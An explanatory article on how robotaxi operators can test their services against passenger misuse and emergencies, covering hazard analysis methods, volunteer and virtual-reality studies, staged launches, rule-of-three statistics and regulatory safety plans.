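Since the 1960s, chemical engineers have used guide words to find ways a plant could go wrong. In a hazard and operability study, they take one step of a process at a time and ask what would happen if, for instance, a pipe had no flow, too much flow or reverse flow. The method suits a taxi ride because the service software is designed for passengers to do particular things at each stage of the trip.

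Suppose a team applies the words "no", "late", "wrong", "repeated" and "reversed" to what a passenger should do at each stage of a trip. In the booked state, the passenger should meet the car, and "late" could describe someone who runs up as it pulls away. During boarding, the passenger should fasten a belt, and "wrong" could describe someone who buckles it behind their back to silence the reminder. During the ride, "reversed" could describe someone who unbuckles to reach a bag. After the trip, "repeated" could describe someone who comes back for an umbrella. The table applies all five words to payment, destination and exit.

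| Guide word | Payment | Destination | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The bank declines the hold | The passenger wants to leave before choosing an address | The passenger sleeps through the arrival |
| Late | The decline arrives after the car has passed the original address | The passenger changes the address as the car pulls in | The passenger gets out just as the car prepares to leave |
| Wrong | A stolen card pays the fare | The passenger picks another station with the same name | The passenger steps out on the traffic side |
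| Repeated | Two taps create two holds | The passenger extends the ride again and again | The passenger gets out, then leans back in for a phone |
| Reversed | The bank takes the money back weeks later | The passenger asks to return to the pickup point | A stranger climbs in as the passenger climbs out |

The stranger is easy to overlook because the customer has done nothing unusual. The software receives much the same signals as it would if a passenger had opened the door but stayed seated.

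To turn an entry into a test, the team adds the starting state, the signals the software will receive and the result that counts as a pass. In the forgotten phone test, the car has stopped, the trip state is "arrived" and the door has just shut. Five seconds later, the passenger reopens the door. The car passes if it stays still until the passenger is clear and the door has closed.

Guide words describe what a passenger does but not why. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) takes two possible causes from an annex to ISO 21448: false recognition, when someone perceives the situation wrongly, and misjudgement, when they choose the wrong action. A passenger who stays in a parked taxi may not have noticed that it has arrived, in which case a louder announcement would help. Another may have noticed the stop but decided to wait for the car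 to move closer to the door, and needs to know that it has finished driving.

The number of cases grows quickly. If a ride has 15 expected actions, applying five guide words to each gives 75 cases with one departure. Combining departures from two different actions adds 2,625 cases (105 pairs of actions × 25 combinations of guide words).

The method also misses events that aren't departures from an expected action, such as a passenger giving birth or firing gel beads out of the window. So the team needs another list, covering what people might do, or what might happen to them, in any small room. Experienced taxi drivers would be good people to help write it.

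### Looking for unsafe commands

A ride can also go wrong when the passenger behaves normally but the software, the car and the staff give one another bad instructions. Developers can look for these failures with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. They search for harmful or missing commands, even where every component works. The analysis can cover any loss that matters to the people involved, such as a lost suitcase or an unpaid fare.

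Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, apply the method to fear and loss of trust in a Level 4 car. The analysis has four steps:

1. Decide which losses matter, which hazards could cause them and what belongs to the system.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram showing who commands what and which information comes back.
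3. Take each command and ask when it would be unsafe: if it never came, if it came when it was harmful, if it came too early, too late or out of order, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could arise, for example from a fault, a poor algorithm, bad input or a mistaken picture of the situation.

In one example, a car turns into a street lined with parked vehicles at dawn, and a dog pulls its walker out from between them. The dog and walker stop short, but the car brakes hard when it could have slowed down and gone round them. Nobody is hurt, so an analyst who counted only injuries might overlook the event. But the occupant is frightened and worries that another vehicle will hit the car from behind.

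Sirgabsou and colleagues list the abrupt braking as an unsafe command, along with an explanation that is missing, late or too detailed, and a car that ignores a passenger's request. They then give each scenario a level based on its severity, its likelihood and how well the design can control it, using a scale modelled on the one ISO 26262 uses for physical safety. Hard braking gets a C and a missing explanation gets a B.

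These levels depend heavily on judgement. In the same list of losses, fear gets a severity of 3 when it comes from a loss of perceived safety and 2 when it comes from a loss of predictability. The researchers suggest questionnaires and heart-rate measurements to make the ratings less subjective, but use neither in the example.

The example also fits a taxi imperfectly because its occupant is a "human driver" who can ask to take control, which a robotaxi passenger cannot do. Sirgabsou and colleagues acknowledge that their single scenario may not cover occupants who are not operators. It is fairly easy to adapt, though, because developers can replace the request for control with a request to stop, and a taxi service has many commands of its own to examine. The next table covers two of them.

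| When the command is unsafe | "Go to the next job" | "Unlock the doors" |
|---|---|---|
| It never comes | A coat looks like a person, and the car blocks the kerb | Passengers cannot leave a smoky cabin |
| It comes when it is harmful | A child is asleep on the back seat | An attacker is standing outside |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | A suitcase is still in the trunk | The doors unlock before the car has stopped |
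| It lasts too long or stops too soon | Does not apply | The doors lock again before a slow passenger pulls the handle |

The column for the doors shows a flaw in the unlock command, which lets passengers escape smoke but could also let an attacker in. Separate commands for the inside and outside handles would let passengers out without letting anyone else in.

STPA takes a lot of work. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) analysed only one hazard for a Level 4 vehicle, driving too close to a pedestrian, and found 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that involved human error in remote driving, and the other 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. They then excluded scenarios involving hardware and communication faults, which ISO 26262 covers, leaving 55. They linked these to 18 triggering conditions,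 such as a low sun that blinds the sensors. Some conditions could trigger more than 40 of the scenarios.

If 20 passenger hazards each produced 103 scenarios, a team would have more than 2,000 to read. Graubohm and colleagues say it is still unclear whether the method can scale up and whether anyone can check that an analysis was thorough. They reject the complaint that STPA is just random brainstorming, because analysts search for the causes of specific unsafe commands and so rely less on one expert's ideas. But the search starts from hazards that people have already written down, so if nobody lists "passenger trapped by an attacker" at the start, the later steps will not add it.

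### Simulated drivers and simulated passengers

Patel and colleagues simulated misuse by a driver rather than a passenger. In their test scenario, an automated car is changing lanes on a two-lane motorway with missing lane markings. When the system reaches its limits, it sounds an alert and displays a message asking the driver to take over by pressing a button on the steering wheel. The driver misuses the system by taking over too late, or by steering too little after taking over, and either could send the car out of its lane. If the driver does nothing, the car should continue with reduced functions and then stop safely at the roadside.

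The researchers built the scenario in a driving simulator made from commercial software, a gaming steering wheel and pedals. The simulator doesn't move, so people using it can't feel the car brake or swerve. The paper demonstrates the approach but doesn't report how drivers behaved or whether the alerts prevented misuse.

Most of this does not apply to a robotaxi, because a passenger never has to take over, but the sequence of prompt, wait and fallback does. The car prompts the passenger, who responds late, wrongly or not at all, and the system must still reach a safe outcome, as in a test of a sleeping passenger. The missing motion would matter more for a robotaxi, however, because a passenger's decision to press the stop button may depend on how the braking felt.

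To test the service software, a tester can simulate a passenger with just a script that opens a door, releases a belt, cancels a stop and cuts the phone's connection, then check which trip state results. At ten seconds each, all 2,625 pairs in the earlier example would take a little over seven hours on one computer, so a company could repeat the tests before every software release.

A scripted passenger does only what the script's author imagined. Testers can partly overcome this by sending events in random order, a technique called fuzzing. They might find that opening the trunk during a payment retry, a combination few people would think of, leaves the doors locked. But fuzzing doesn't show how often a real passenger would do this or what they would do next.

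### Volunteers on a test track

The US road-safety agency commissioned the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to observe real people, in a study reported in *Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (Anderson, Klauer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 42 people aged 19 to 71 and told them they were testing a ride-hailing app. The participants rode in pairs of strangers, along with a researcher posing as another participant. The researcher had hidden emergency stop buttons because the cars could follow a programmed path round staged obstacles but could not react to an unplanned one, such as a deer.

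Each participant rode in three vehicles on a closed track: an ordinary car with a driver, a similar car with its driving controls removed, and a van with two rows of seats facing each other. Rides lasted five to eight minutes at no more than 20 mph. A screen at each seat displayed the conditions for departure. The ride could not start until all the doors were shut and everyone had fastened a belt and pressed a button to request it. Anyone who pressed the button too early saw a flashing symbol and heard a chime for eight seconds.

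Participants had fastened their belts before requesting the start on 94% of the 126 trips. The seven exceptions involved six people. Two were in the ordinary car and five in the driverless one, a difference small enough to be chance. Three of the six people were already reaching for the belt when they pressed the button. The other three began to buckle up 1.29 seconds after the reminder on average, and had finished by 6.88 seconds.

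The 94% is probably higher than a taxi company should expect. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which only 57% of passengers said they buckled up in ride-hailing cars, and other research that put the figure as low as 26%. People often behave better when they know someone is studying them (the Hawthorne effect). These volunteers had signed a consent form, were earning $60 and were riding with strangers in everyday roles that gave them little reason to show off. Some admitted that they don't usually wear a belt in the back but felt they had to because the trip would not start otherwise.

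That admission weakens the headline figure but supports the design of the start condition, under which no vehicle moved with an unfastened belt. But American drivers so disliked a similar device, required in new cars from 1973, that Congress repealed the requirement in 1974. Anderson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which persistent chimes raised belt use more than a device that blocked the gear lever. The start condition also doesn't affect someone who unbuckles a minute later, and the study measured belt use only at the start.

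The researchers excluded people prone to motion sickness and did not study groups of friends or people who had been drinking. A Friday-night service will carry all of these passengers, sometimes together, and the researchers note that many people use ride-hailing services because they have been drinking.

### Emergencies in virtual reality

Virtual reality let British researchers expose volunteers to fires and collisions. For the Department for Transport's *User requirements to enable passengers of automated passenger services (APS) to perform* (2025), the research agency Lacuna and Loughborough University recruited 91 people from the English Midlands, including ten children who came with their parents. The team sought people with disabilities and a mix of ages, religions and ethnic backgrounds, because British equality law protects these characteristics.

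The researchers built six emergencies:

- a pedestrian trying to open the door at a red light
- a fellow passenger falling ill
- the car missing its stop at a library
- a flooded road
- a fire with doors that would not open
- a collision from behind

Each volunteer experienced three scenes, chosen at random, so about 45 people would have experienced each one. A scene lasted 10 to 15 seconds, but the researchers repeated it while participants described what they were thinking and what they would do. Some took part alone and others in groups of four, and everyone discussed the experience afterwards.

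The team derived six stages of an emergency from these discussions. Passengers have to notice the problem, assess it, decide what to do, operate the car's controls, communicate with other people and deal with the aftermath. In an ordinary taxi, the driver handles much of this. The stages are a useful checklist for the other test methods, because a test that ends when the passenger presses a button covers only the first four. Apollo Go's passengers in Wuhan had trouble at the fifth stage, communication, when their calls for help did not get through.

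Disabled, older and young participants were the most likely to face difficulties. The most common need was clear information that everyone could perceive, followed by a safe way out. Some needs conflict, because blind passengers need spoken alerts and deaf passengers need visual ones, but some autistic passengers may find flashing lights and voices together overwhelming. Passengers could choose their alerts when booking, but that would not help a companion who never used the app.

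The study also found that fear of prejudice or misjudgement could make some passengers unwilling to ask for help. Male participants wanted cameras and sound recording so that nobody would misinterpret their efforts to help another passenger. A test that attributes silence only to sleep, illness or a broken microphone would leave out passengers who can speak but are afraid to.

This evidence is more useful for identifying passengers' needs than for predicting their behaviour. Participants knew the fire was not real, and they mostly reported what they would do. A moderator sat with them in the virtual car and prompted them to consider how their own characteristics affected their responses, which may have made those characteristics seem more important. A 15-second scene cannot reproduce an hour on an expressway with nobody answering. Participants had to be able to use public transport independently,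 so the study excluded some of the people who would need the most help.

Neither study shows how often passengers will misbehave. The British volunteers experienced emergencies but didn't cause them, and the American ones had little opportunity to cause any. Researchers could also hire actors. The hidden researcher in Virginia let the participants act first so as not to influence them, but in a different trial that person could refuse to buckle up, pretend to faint or argue about the destination. The researchers could then observe how the car, the support staff and the other passengers responded. They would need to plan this carefully, because a volunteer who believed the emergency was real might call an ambulance or climb out into the road.

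### Opening the doors gradually

Companies usually open their services to the public in stages. They typically start with a trained employee behind the wheel, then let employees ride without a driver, then admit a limited group of customers, and finally open to everyone. California builds some of these stages into its permits. Companies in the state's pilot programmes may carry members of the public, but they need a separate deployment permit to charge fares.

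The early stages of testing are much better at testing the driving than the passengers. Employees who ride as passengers know the rules and have a reason to follow them, since they answer to the developer. Pilot services that offer free rides don't test what happens when a passenger dodges the fare or has a card declined. AAMVA, an association of American and Canadian motor vehicle officials, similarly suggests in *Safe Testing and Deployment of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems Guidelines* (2022) that misuse is less likely during tests, when users know the vehicle well and the developer closely controls its use.

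A company can plan the stages of its launch to learn more about passengers. It could open in the daytime first, then add Friday nights with extra support staff, and add more cars only after seeing how many passengers fall asleep. It could start charging a small group before everyone else. Before each stage, it should decide what would make it pause, because pausing is harder once customers rely on the service.

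After an incident, the company should reproduce what happened, fix it and add the case to the tests it runs on every new software version. It should also test similar cases. For example, after a Waymo left San Jose's airport with a passenger's suitcase, the company could test what happens when a latch jams, the phone connection is slow, or only one of two passengers has luggage.

All of this depends on good records. AAMVA recommends that companies record the actions of both the vehicle and the person using it, with the time and location, so that investigators can establish what happened. Its guidance is mostly about drivers, so a useful record for a taxi would also include doors, belts, the trunk, screen and app buttons, changes of trip state and calls to support, all timed by the same clock. Investigators could use such a log to tell whether the ride ended before Di Jin pressed the trunk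 button or whether the latch failed.

### What 3,000 uneventful trips can prove

At each stage, somebody has to decide whether enough trips have passed without a failure. Statisticians have a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If nothing has gone wrong in *n* independent trips, the true failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/*n*.

The rule comes from asking how bad the service could be and still have such a run of luck. If each trip fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* trips without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

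(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost the same as −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With 3,000 trips, the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 trips. A service that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of completing all 3,000 without a failure.

The table compares these limits with Waymo's September volume in California, about 51,000 rides a day. The last column assumes a pilot fleet of 50 cars that each provide 19 rides a day.

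| Trips without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at California's volume, at that limit | Time for the pilot fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 510 | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 51 | 3 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 32 days |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | One every 20 days | 8.6 years |

Three days without a failure is quite good evidence when the failure is playing the wrong song, but weak evidence when it is leaving a passenger in danger, which must be much rarer. A pilot fleet cannot show in a reasonable time that a failure rate is very low, so the company has to rely partly on its analysis and simulations.

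Rules for handling passengers are even harder to test, because most trips do not involve the behaviour a given rule covers. Suppose one passenger in 1,000 falls asleep. In 3,000 trips the company will meet about three sleepers. If it handles all three well, the exact formula still gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of sleepers it mishandles. Three successes therefore prove very little, and the shortcut would lead to the same conclusion, although it is inaccurate with so few cases. Even if Waymo had perfectly handled all 99 sleeping passengers who led to emergency calls in Austin, the limit would still be about 3%.

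The company should therefore count sleeping passengers, declined cards and open doors separately, as well as counting trips. It can stage these events to get more of them, but the rule assumes that trips are independent and resemble future ones. Running the same script 3,000 times on the same software amounts to one test, and having the same two actors pretend to sleep 3,000 times adds little more. Similarly, 3,000 lunchtime rides by employees don't show how the taxis will cope with passengers on New Year's Eve.

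If one trip fails, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the company would need about 4,700 trips, including the failed one, to support the same claim of 1 in 1,000. But the company will presumably also fix the software, and strictly the count then starts again from zero, because the new version has no record. The company could reasonably carry over some of its old evidence if the change affected only the trunk latch, but not if it had retrained the model that monitors the cabin.

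The rule also shows the limits of small studies. None of the 42 people in the Virginia study tried to sit in the driver's seat of the car without controls. The researchers had excluded that seat, but even if they hadn't, zero cases would be consistent with up to 7% of passengers trying it.

### What companies have to show

Under rules from 2020, California's Public Utilities Commission requires a company to submit a passenger safety plan before it can deploy a driverless passenger service. The company must explain how it will deal with hostile people, protect passengers who share a car with strangers, help passengers find, enter and leave the right car, and answer calls for help promptly. It must also explain how these measures will work for disabled passengers and how it will learn from complaints.

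These are close to the right questions, and much of what the public knows about Waymo's procedures comes from its plan. But a plan describes what staff and software should do, and a company can complete one without stating how often the procedure works. It might promise to call 911 for a passenger who needs help, for example, without reporting what share of those passengers staff identified in time.

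Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit for automated passenger services. Before granting one, the authorities must consider whether the service will improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled people. Permit holders must publish reports on what they do for those passengers and how they safeguard all passengers. The Department for Transport commissioned its virtual-reality research partly to help decide how much emergency support operators must provide. Reports from real services could eventually provide evidence that a 15-second simulation cannot, especially if they include figures as well as plans.

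UL 4600, a voluntary American standard that Koopman helped to write, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. It lists many hazards for the developer to consider, including misuse, but sets no particular test or pass mark. For sleeping passengers, a company might claim that anyone in medical danger gets help within a stated time. It would support this with staged tests, response times and records of real calls. An assessor could then ask how Ditto Kasendar's hour in a parked Waymo fits the claim.

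Sirgabsou and colleagues point out that UL 4600, like ISO 21448, deals with physical safety. A company could therefore satisfy an assessor and still have a poor procedure for a frightened passenger.

AAMVA's 2022 guidance defines misuse as using automated features improperly, such as a driver not taking control when told to. It defines abuse as intentional or malicious use for an unlawful purpose, from drug running to terrorism. The San Francisco burglar who left a yoga studio in a Waymo would fit that definition, even though he may have followed every instruction in the car. Someone who falls asleep would not clearly fit either definition. The recommendations are voluntary, and AAMVA is neutral on whether states should regulate the technology. In 2024, AAMVA replaced the 2022 guidance with *Guidelines for Regulating Vehicles with Automated Driving Systems*.

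Waymo, Zoox, Tesla and Baidu do not appear to have published the results of their own tests with difficult passengers. Their rider guides and safety plans leave out how many sleepers, fights or blocked doors the companies staged, what counted as a pass, and how often the cars failed. The companies may have good reasons to withhold some details, since describing exactly which behaviour the cameras miss would help people evade detection.

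Publishing totals would be much less risky. For each common problem, a company could publish the number of rides, the number of cases, how many the software resolved alone, how many needed a person and how many ended with an emergency crew. Anyone could then apply the rule of three to a record with no failures, or compare Austin's 99 calls with the number of passengers who simply woke up.
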